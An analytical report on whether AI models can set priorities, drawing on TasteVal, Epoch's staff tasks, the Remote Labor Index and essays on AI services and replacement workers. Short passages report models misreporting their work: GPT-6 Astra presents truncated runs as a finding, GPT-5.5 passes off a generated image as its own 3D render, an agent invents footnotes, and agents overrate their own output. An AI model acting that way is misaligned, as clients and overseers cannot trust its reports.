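compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needed to reach it

This formula uses the final score of the worse attempt, and counts that attempt as having used its whole budget. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the expert finished with after 40, its multiplier is 2.

### More efficient than the best expert

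Each model made six attempts at each task. The table gives the average multipliers for five of the 20 models.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | – |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Opus 5.5's result equals what the best expert had achieved after about 17 of the 40 hours. This is a demanding comparison, because it sets the model's average attempt against the best human attempt. Each Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. However, the experts worked without AI, which most researchers at AI companies now use, so a comparison with experts using AI would be more realistic.

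The exact figure of 2.3 is uncertain. Multipliers often differed by factors of ten or more between tasks, so a different set of eight might have given a quite different average. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also refused one of the tasks, which left seven. The figure is also partly indirect, because the formula gives a model no credit for improving on the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then converted the results using Opus 5.0's comparison with the experts.

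They are more confident about the trend. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). But the quality of the models' final results, measured as a share of the expert's improvement over a weak starting solution, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

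The shape of the learning curve could explain part of this difference. If an expert makes most progress early and very little in the last 20 hours, a model that gets close to the expert's final score needs only a slightly better result to save many hours. Its multiplier can then rise quickly while its final results improve slowly. Efficiency that doubles every three months therefore doesn't mean that research judgement becomes twice as good in that time.

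### How the models used their budgets

Newer models kept making progress for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 chip hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. Older models such as o1 often found one solution that worked and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings.

The models were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped early because an idea looked poor. Habits like these could be costly in a shop, where sales vary from day to day and a manager can easily mistake a lucky week for the effect of a price change.

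More thinking may help models choose experiments. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It more often predicted results and wrote down what would make it abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38%, although the confidence interval includes zero improvement. How well a model prioritises may depend partly on the software around it, as with the coding harnesses in the Princeton CEO-Bench.

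Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the split between Researcher and Coder had held the models back. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it achieved with a separate Coder.

### Clear goals and quick feedback

TasteVal's tasks are long compared with those of most benchmarks. Jaffe and Sherburn assumed salaries of $119 an hour, and at that rate the experts' average cost would pay for at most 77 hours of work, or about two working weeks. But scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes, so the Researcher finds out quickly whether an idea worked, unlike the head of a company.

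The goal is also explicit. To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn wrote versions of four tasks that left out how solutions would be scored. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The experts never tried these harder versions and might have done worse on them too, so the models' performance relative to people may have fallen less than the multipliers did.

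When the score was missing, both models made their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data for testing, and the results were often a poor guide to the real score. Managers also have to work out how to measure success, and the newer model was better at this here, although it did not have to discover that a fixed hidden score existed.

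### Who chooses the question

In every TasteVal task, someone else has chosen the problem. A model could be excellent at finding the best training data for a small language model without knowing whether that project is worth a month of a research team's time. Epoch AI has tested models on several staff tasks, including planning a project of this kind.

The submissions contained no major new ideas either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of them by originality, and none included a component that was absent from the published literature. The most efficient attempts mostly combined known methods. The human submissions also had no new components, and 72% of them combined known methods.

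*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes a little closer to testing whether models can choose a research question. Models had to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. However, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which project would turn out better. TasteVal's scores don't depend on anyone's opinion, because its experiments were actually run.

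The difference between choosing experiments and choosing problems also affects forecasts of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the trend they measured into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research taste alone would keep AI progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. But they had to assume that models are improving as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, and TasteVal provides no evidence for that.

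### How far the result supports transfer

TasteVal is strong evidence against the claim that today's models can carry out instructions but can't set priorities, because the Researcher had nothing to execute and the best model still beat the experts. TasteVal is much weaker evidence that training on one kind of work improves a model's ability to set priorities in another. AI research consists largely of code, mathematics and numerical results, and companies train models heavily on all three. Pretraining also includes a vast number of machine-learning papers, which describe what other researchers tried and how well it worked. The tasks were secret, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answers, but they were still working in a familiar field.

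Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments, though outsiders can't confirm this. If they aren't, the improvement since 2025 could be a by-product of general progress, as the general view predicts. A better test would use the same split between choosing experiments and carrying them out, but in a field further from the models' training. For example, a model and human chemists could each direct a series of chemistry experiments, with the same technician carrying out all the instructions. If the model was far less efficient than the chemists, the narrow view would look stronger.

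### Use inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AI companies' own records show how much of their research they already leave to AI, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes tracking this publicly. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

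IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic used an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks in each category, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

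Under this definition, Claude can lead a project that a person chose, so the 26% doesn't measure how often Claude set the priorities. The rise from under 1% is also less dramatic than it looks, because work counts only once it reaches the "leads" level. A modest improvement across many tasks just below that level could raise the figure sharply. Claude also rated its own contribution, so any tendency to overrate its work would affect the result.

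Google DeepMind gave a more cautious account a month later in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. People were still involved in the research.

Anthropic estimated how much of the work AI leads, while Google DeepMind judged whether AI was making the whole research process much faster, so both findings could be true of the same company. If an agent takes over the coding for an experiment that then has to wait a week for computing time, AI has led more of the work, but the result arrives hardly any sooner.

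Anthropic's figure also doesn't show whether Claude made good decisions, or whether people kept control of the remaining work because they had to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People may divide the work this way because Claude chooses badly, or because they know what they want.

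METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between August and October. According to Globaia, a website that summarises METR's findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly through help for human researchers. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. These estimates are hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

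Google DeepMind's position is less clear. In late November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. People could still be involved in that process, but his claim is hard to reconcile with October's finding of no significant acceleration, unless the effect of AI grew quickly in between or the two statements used different standards.

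## Whole jobs: Epoch's staff tasks and the Remote Labor Index

TasteVal gave models a research problem and a way to score their progress, but employees often start with much less. Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own staff's work. In October 2026, the two best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, too few for Epoch to accept the work without changes. In a broader test, the Remote Labor Index, the best model matched paid freelancers on about 16% of projects. Both tests are closer to real jobs than most benchmarks, but many of the failures had little to do with strategy.

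### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an earlier and much smaller trial by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch. Ho was puzzled that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic tasks from many occupations, yet AI still had little visible effect on the economy. He thought this was because benchmarks have to be quick and easy to grade, so their developers choose tidy tasks with a clear end. He instead took three tasks that Epoch's staff had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and asked whether he would use the result.

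| Task | Result in February 2026 | When Ho gave AI an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from survey data | A readable draft that Ho would rather have rewritten from scratch | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Most of the text on Substack, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

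The economic model has more than 40 parameters that a visitor can change. Claude Code quickly produced a site that looked good, but the site predicted far less economic growth than the original. The agent had access to the original site, so it could have found the error by comparing the two.

Ho chose the article's subject and supplied the data. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and explained one surprising result without evidence. Ho gave about 40 comments over two rounds, and the revisions fixed some problems but introduced others.

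The third task takes Ho about two hours and is mostly tedious. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the whole document. A second agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

Ho picked tasks he thought would test long-term planning and taste, among other things. But he set the goals himself, and the failures he describes are mostly errors of execution and checking. He found the article easier to produce than the website, yet expected AI to take longer to learn it, partly because improvements in writing are hard to measure and partly because AI companies can earn more from coding.

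Some of Ho's forecasts may already be too cautious. He gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding the website by the end of 2026, partly because he expected METR's time horizon to reach about one day by then. He guessed that the website would take a person several days, and the horizon has since reached about a working week.

### Eleven tasks and an employee's standard

Epoch has since turned Ho's experiment into a larger test, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises. The test has 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. As Mantell and Stewart explain, each of the six models received roughly the background information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

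Epoch graded the work with rubrics, which listed the same requirements that it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

A model that scores 65% may be able to do much less than 65% of the work unsupervised. By the pⁿ formula, a model with a 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten about 1% of the time. With a 90% chance for each, it would meet all ten 35% of the time, and with a 98% chance, 82%. The share of usable work could therefore rise quickly while the average score rises quite slowly.

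But real requirements aren't equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier ones. If the last few need a skill that models lack, their scores could stay below 100% for a long time.

The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have learned to do, the average will understate how well models can do Epoch's work as a whole.

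In some ways the test is stricter with models than an employer would be with a new employee. A new employee can ask a colleague what a request means, and most drafts are revised. Ho gave Claude two rounds of comments because colleagues comment on his own articles too. A score of 100% means the work is ready to use, so it would be fairer to compare models' scores with those of employees' first drafts.

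In November, Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Models may still have improved a good deal since October, because a model can meet nearly every requirement and fall short of the standard.

### A pilot experiment with blank answers

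In one of the research tasks, GPT-6 Astra did much of the assignment but still produced something misleading. It had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial meant to find problems before the full version. The experiment evaluated other AI models, so Astra had to set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if the limit on output length is too low, they reach it before giving an answer. Astra set the limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

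A model that answers 80% of questions correctly when it finishes would score only about 62% if 22% of its runs stopped early and counted as wrong. A model that reasons at greater length would lose even more, so the experiment could rank a better model below a worse one.

Setting the budget too low was an ordinary mistake of the kind pilots are meant to catch. The misreading was more serious. A careful researcher would have looked at some of the blank runs, noticed that they had hit the limit, raised it and started again.

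Jaffe and Sherburn found a similar weakness in TasteVal, where models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. But models in TasteVal could quickly get a score for each solution, and a badly designed experiment would often lead to a poor score. A pilot has no such score, so Astra had to detect the problem without one. This may partly explain why models can beat experts at choosing experiments in TasteVal and still fail at Epoch's research tasks.

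### Judgement, context and visual work

On Epoch's tasks, the leading models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. In research design, for instance, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with well-defined work.

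This pattern fits both views. The narrow view predicts it, because well-defined tasks are the easiest to train on, and the general view allows for models doing somewhat worse on tasks they weren't trained for. A model that scores 65% on such varied work has learned more than a few isolated skills, although companies may have trained it on many kinds of office work.

The cause of a particular failure is harder to identify. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and supplied many examples of its own style, the model produced a chart with far too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. The model had the examples, so it didn't lack context. It may have lacked the visual skill to see that its chart was cluttered, or it may have failed to decide what readers most needed to know, which would be a small failure of prioritisation.

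Epoch could distinguish between these explanations by dividing the work as TasteVal does, with the model describing in words what the graphic should show and a human designer drawing it. If the result was clear, the model's problem would be drawing, but if the description asked for ten facts when two were enough, the model would be failing to prioritise.

Ho's trial suggests that missing context matters too. He thought Claude's prose held back the article less than its poor data analysis and graphs and its limited knowledge of his preferences as a writer. Companies could provide some of the missing context by giving agents more background or better memory. Neither would have helped Astra with its pilot, because the evidence of the mistake was already in its results.

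### 240 freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and product design. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index's 240 projects came from a group of 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

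An agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. An agent gets no credit for work that is almost as good, so its automation rate can't be compared directly with a score on Epoch's rubrics.

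Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the following rates. The numbers of projects are calculated from them.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% for Fable 5 in its July coverage of the update. That figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish, according to The Decoder. The two percentages correspond to 35 of 218 projects and 38 of 240, so the evaluators apparently judged the other 22 later and accepted three. With 240 projects, the margin of error on Fable 5's rate is about five percentage points either way. Fable 5 dates from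 the middle of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

Better software explains some of the rise from 2.5%. For the three newest models in the table, the Center for AI Safety used Claude Code or Codex and added a tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs. Each agent had more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It could spend $50 on computing, or $150 for Fable 5 because that model costs more to run. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer was satisfied or the money ran out. The earlier agents had different set-ups, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the models.

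The reviewer helped because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. This is further evidence that agents are weak at checking their work, but also that software can partly make up for it. An employer who only cares about the finished product wouldn't mind whether one agent or two made it.

GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on the choice of tasks. The model matched industry experts on GDPval but had an automation rate of only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Neither result is a general measure of how close the model was to doing people's jobs.

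### Rings, floor plans and faked renders

Much of the Remote Labor Index is design and 3D work, and a model can fail at such work without being bad at strategy. In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and asked for a 3D model and realistic images in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. The client had already decided everything important about the ring, so the model fell short in craft rather than strategy.

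Another client supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image of the bathroom, but it had made the image with an image generator instead of rendering its own 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. The failure was partly a lack of skill and partly dishonesty about it. A client who accepted the picture might not discover the problem until a builder needed the model.

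A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues cites a breakdown of failures on the index. The work was below professional standard in 45.6% of them and incomplete or malformed in another 35.7%. These categories describe the finished product, not the cause of the failure. Poor planning could explain some of the incomplete work, but planning time better would not fix a clumsy 3D model.

Agents are also poor judges of this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It adjusted the judge to match human ratings of four earlier models, then tried it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress.

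The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because it had to operate the same professional software that agents struggle with. To catch GPT-5.5's fake, for example, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect it. An agent with this weakness would have trouble managing a design project even if it had excellent priorities, because it couldn't tell which parts needed more work.

### Longer projects were no harder

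The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. For that reason, it doesn't calculate a time horizon from the index. If agents failed mainly because they couldn't maintain a coherent plan over a long time, their success rates should have fallen on longer projects.

Whether agents succeeded seems to have depended more on the kind of work than on how long it would take a person. They failed at some tasks that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

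This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that poor long-term planning mainly limits agents on these projects. A job may take a person 20 hours but involve few decisions that depend on one another, such as drawing 40 similar pictures. The longer projects may also have included more of the work that agents are good at, which could hide a real effect of length. A clearer test would compare short and long projects of the same type, such as a single room and a whole house, with the same software and files.

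### Linked tasks and thousands of documents

AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, consists of linked tasks within simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of documents. An agent has to find the few documents that matter, and a mistake in an early report may carry over into later ones. The test should therefore reveal failures of memory and context that a single freelance project would not.

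But an agent could do poorly because it searched badly, forgot an earlier decision, or understood everything and still recommended the wrong course. People also lose track of details in thousands of files, so a score is hard to interpret without results from professionals given the same documents and time. Even in a very long project, whoever wrote the assignments may have made the most important choices.

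### Who decides what work is needed

Clients in the Remote Labor Index have already made most of the strategic decisions by the time they write a brief. One brief asks for a flat-style animated advert of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, set to a recording the client provides. Somebody at the company had already decided to pay for an advert, chosen its style and approved its script. A marketing manager would have had to decide whether an advert was worth the money, or whether the company should hire another tree surgeon first.

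The index also excludes projects that require interaction with the client or whose results take a long time to evaluate. This makes grading practical, because an evaluator can judge a finished video without waiting to see whether it attracts customers. But the agent never has to find out that a client has asked for the wrong thing, or change its plan after disappointing sales.

Epoch's tasks leave more to the agent. It has to propose research directions, choose what belongs in a graphic and work out what a result means, and the leading models were weaker at these parts. But Epoch's staff chose the 11 tasks, so no model had to decide whether Epoch should spend the week on a report about data centres or on a new data tool.

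Most tests of economically valuable work have this limitation. In a February 2026 report for Epoch AI, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham concluded that models will become more useful as they progress on such tests, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which the staff mostly prepare questions in advance. Even if a model wrote better questions than they do, someone would still have to understand them and think of good follow-ups during the conversation.

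A more direct test would keep the quality of the work constant and vary only who chooses the projects. Epoch could give a model and one of its researchers the same list of ideas, the same budget and the same information about Epoch's readers, and ask each to pick five projects. The same staff would then carry out all the chosen projects without knowing who had picked them. Epoch would have to wait months to find out which projects had been worth doing, and it would have to pay its staff to carry out even the model's bad choices.

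## What the evidence implies for replacing human workers

In any organisation, somebody has to decide which projects are worth doing. If AI systems stay bad at this, companies can leave it to people or pay for a replacement worker, meaning an AI system that takes over a whole job, including deciding what to do. The argument that someone will have to build replacement workers runs as follows:

1. Training AI systems on specific skills leaves them weak at prioritising and planning.
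2. Organisations need both.
3. So either people keep those parts of the work, or someone must train AI systems to do whole jobs.

The conclusion does not account for transfer between tasks. If training on code, office work and research also makes models better at planning, developers may unintentionally build systems that can do whole jobs. A company that doesn't need an AI to replace a worker may also still find one profitable. There are therefore three separate questions: whether AI replacements for workers are needed, whether they would be profitable, and whether they would be developed unintentionally.

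### Planning a business and running one

AI systems plan badly in some settings and well in others. Models that excel at coding bankrupted a simulated software company, but in TasteVal the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a much vaguer problem. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning, before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, set prices and drew up a marketing plan. Mollick would have been impressed to get this from a team of MBA students at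 the end of a semester. The model estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success.

Mollick stopped before the launch, partly out of concern that the business would take customers' money without giving them something worthwhile. Mollick thought a few hours of human work a week could be enough for a real attempt at the idea, but that AI probably can't yet run a business consistently by itself. In Andon Labs' trial, the same model, Fable 5.2, ran five real businesses and lost money on all of them, which supports that caution. But the model did choose one idea out of 22, which is prioritisation, so "weak at prioritising and planning" is too broad a description of its shortcomings.

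The missing skill may be learning on the job. Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a similar problem in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or talked to the team. If this is the main weakness, training on simulations of whole jobs would only partly fix it, because the model would still start each new job knowing nothing about the company.

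### Planning at every level of a company

Organisations need people or systems that set priorities. If only a few leaders did this, a company could automate everyone else and keep the leaders. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly distinguish the leaders of companies and countries from software developers, engineers and artists. They do so because other people can judge a program or a bridge design on its merits, but nobody can judge a leader's strategy with confidence until it has been carried out.

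A reader of the essay objected that scientists and engineers make long-term plans too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but it wasn't obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

Even small technical jobs involve priorities. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the programmer ezyang imagines asking a coding agent for a simple calculator. Adding automated tests and crash reporting would be ridiculous, but if the user plans to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. A senior engineer is expected to find out which situation applies, even if nobody mentions it. An agent that can't do this needs a person to spell out what matters, so people keep more of the work than a job description would suggest.

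### Specialised services with people in charge

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) made the most detailed case that nobody needs a single AI system that can do everything. He proposed a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a limited task. When somebody needs a task that no existing service covers, other services would design, build and test a new one. Customers care about how good, reliable and cheap the result is, so Drexler saw no compelling reason to combine all these abilities in one agent with its own broad goals.

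Drexler expected people to keep control of strategy. AI has to make the decision when speed is critical, as in missile defence, but strategy allows time to think. An AI system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also offer a person excellent options. The person could then choose with little delay, while handing over the choice would bring growing risks and diminishing benefits.

This argument is about who should have authority, and it assumes that the AI already gives excellent strategic advice. If models plan badly, the options they offer will be poor, and the person will have to plan as well as choose. Drexler's proposal therefore doesn't explain how to make up for weak planning. He also thought that so many people wanted to build general agents that they probably would unless somebody actively prevented it.

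Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler and replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on the blog Thinking Complete. Ngo was sympathetic to the claim that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that complex work divides neatly into services. He used his own reply as an example. To write it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

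Ngo also thought that many services would need the same underlying abilities, so it would be more efficient to combine them in one system that could learn new tasks quickly. Something would also have to coordinate the services, and a system that could do this for any new task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. Such a system would be much like the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

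In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI later called it absurd to think that AI could automate the whole economy by mastering every task that takes one second, even though any large task can in principle be split into tiny ones. His reasons are that each piece depends on context from the others and that it becomes hard to tell which piece caused a good or bad result.

Ngo has been largely right about how companies build AI. In January 2022 he still expected unified systems instead of modular ones, according to a correction in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 208*, and the same few general models now write software, run vending machines and play board games. Drexler's picture better fits how people use these models. A typical user gives a general model a limited task and decides what to do with the result, and developers often have one copy of a model check another's work.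 The AI-run businesses described earlier are experiments, so Ngo's worry that companies would remove their human leaders hasn't really been tested yet.

### Whether AI would be the better strategist

Barak and Edelman expected people to keep the strategy for a different reason. They thought AI would have little or no advantage at it. They imagined two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They argued that the second company wouldn't have a decisive advantage, because beyond a certain point the future is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its advantage shrinks for longer forecasts.

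Barak and Edelman supported this with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to lead companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for those who became doctors, but the chief executives earned three times as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information, they reasoned, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores.

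The Swedish figures suggest that companies pay their leaders for something other than test scores. But they cover only the human range, so they can't show how useful a much greater ability would be. An AI system might also replace a human strategist because it costs less, even if it is no better. And people don't always remain useful partners as machines improve. Barak and Edelman themselves note that teams of a person and a chess program used to beat programs playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after the program AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer added anything.

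Barak and Edelman's main forecast has held up so far, since AI is far more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Their view of training has held up less well. In 2022 they thought the most exciting advances had come from methods other than RL, which had worked mainly in games. Epoch AI now describes RL environments as central to how the leading companies train their models. Those models can complete software tasks that take a person about a week, but Barak and Edelman's examples of strategy run for ten years or more, and no agent has managed a business for nearly that long.

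### How much one person can produce

If people do keep the planning, it limits how much they gain from AI. Suppose that planning takes up a share s of a job, AI can't help with it at all, and AI makes the rest of the work k times faster. Then:

output per person = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

If a person spends four hours of a 40-hour week planning, so that s is 10%, and AI makes the other 36 hours of work 20 times faster, that work takes 1.8 hours. The person then finishes the old week's work in 5.8 hours and can produce about 6.9 times as much in a full week. Output can never rise more than tenfold, however fast the AI becomes, because the four hours of planning remain.

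| Planning share | Speed-up of the rest | Output per person | People needed to do the work of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 times | 6.9 times | 15 |
| 10% | 40 times | 8.2 times | 13 |
| 10% | No limit | 10 times | 10 |
| 5% | 20 times | 10.3 times | 10 |
| 25% | 20 times | 3.5 times | 29 |

Doubling the AI's speed raises output from 6.9 to 8.2 times the original level, while automating half the planning without that speedup raises it to 10.3 times. Planning therefore becomes the more valuable thing to automate. Making the planning 20 times faster would have raised output by only about 10% before AI sped up the other work, but afterwards it nearly triples output, from 6.9 to 20 times the original level.

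The last column shows how a company could employ far fewer people even if no AI agent can do a worker's whole job. If customers want no more than before, 15 people can do the work of 100. If they want twice as much, the company needs 29 people. All 100 keep their jobs only if demand grows to 6.9 times its current level, which could happen if the product becomes much cheaper.

The calculation may overstate the gain. It assumes that someone who used to plan for four hours a week can plan equally well for 28, and it leaves out the time needed to check the AI's work. If checking takes another four hours for each amount of output that used to take a week, the gain falls from 6.9 times to 4.1. And if Ngo and Ho are right that work doesn't divide neatly, a manager who no longer handles the details may plan less well. On the other hand, some plans don't need more time as output grows. A decision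 to enter a new market takes about as long whether the company sells a thousand products there or ten thousand.

### Whether replacement workers would pay

With these numbers, a company that uses human planners already produces far more per person than before, so it can do without replacement workers. But planning now accounts for 69% of the time each piece of work takes, which gives the company a strong reason to automate that too. Ngo expected this kind of pressure to reach chief executives. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI system suggests or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other ways AI might become a threat.

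Drexler argued that human control need not take much time, because a leader in a hurry could scan the options and choose by instinct. But a leader who does this adds little judgement. The company might still want someone who can take legal responsibility or whom shareholders trust, though that is a much smaller job than planning.

Aschenbrenner suggested another reason to buy replacement workers. Companies have to reorganise their work to benefit from AI that can do only parts of a job. A "drop-in remote worker" would join the company like a new employee, read its messages, use its software and work independently for weeks to complete a project. He thought this would be so much easier to adopt that many companies might still be integrating the partial tools when drop-in workers became available. The economic effect could then come suddenly, which he compared to a sonic boom.

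Drop-in AI workers may not be easy to adopt. Ho asked why AI hadn't taken over email, given that models could already write good messages quickly. He looked through the emails he had received and found that answering them often required knowledge of earlier conversations or his own preferences, which a model didn't have. To supply that knowledge, a company might have to record its staff's conversations, and would then have to deal with privacy and security. A human replacement needs the same knowledge but can pick up much of it by talking to colleagues.

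Training agents to do whole jobs is also difficult. Barak and Edelman point out that if every action risks a dead end, the chance of earning a reward shrinks exponentially as attempts get longer, as in the pⁿ formula. Several people Epoch AI interviewed about the market for training environments wanted tasks that a model completes at least 2% to 3% of the time. If the risk of a dead end is 1% per action, the success rate falls to 2% after about 390 actions, so an agent has to become more reliable before it can usefully train on longer tasks.

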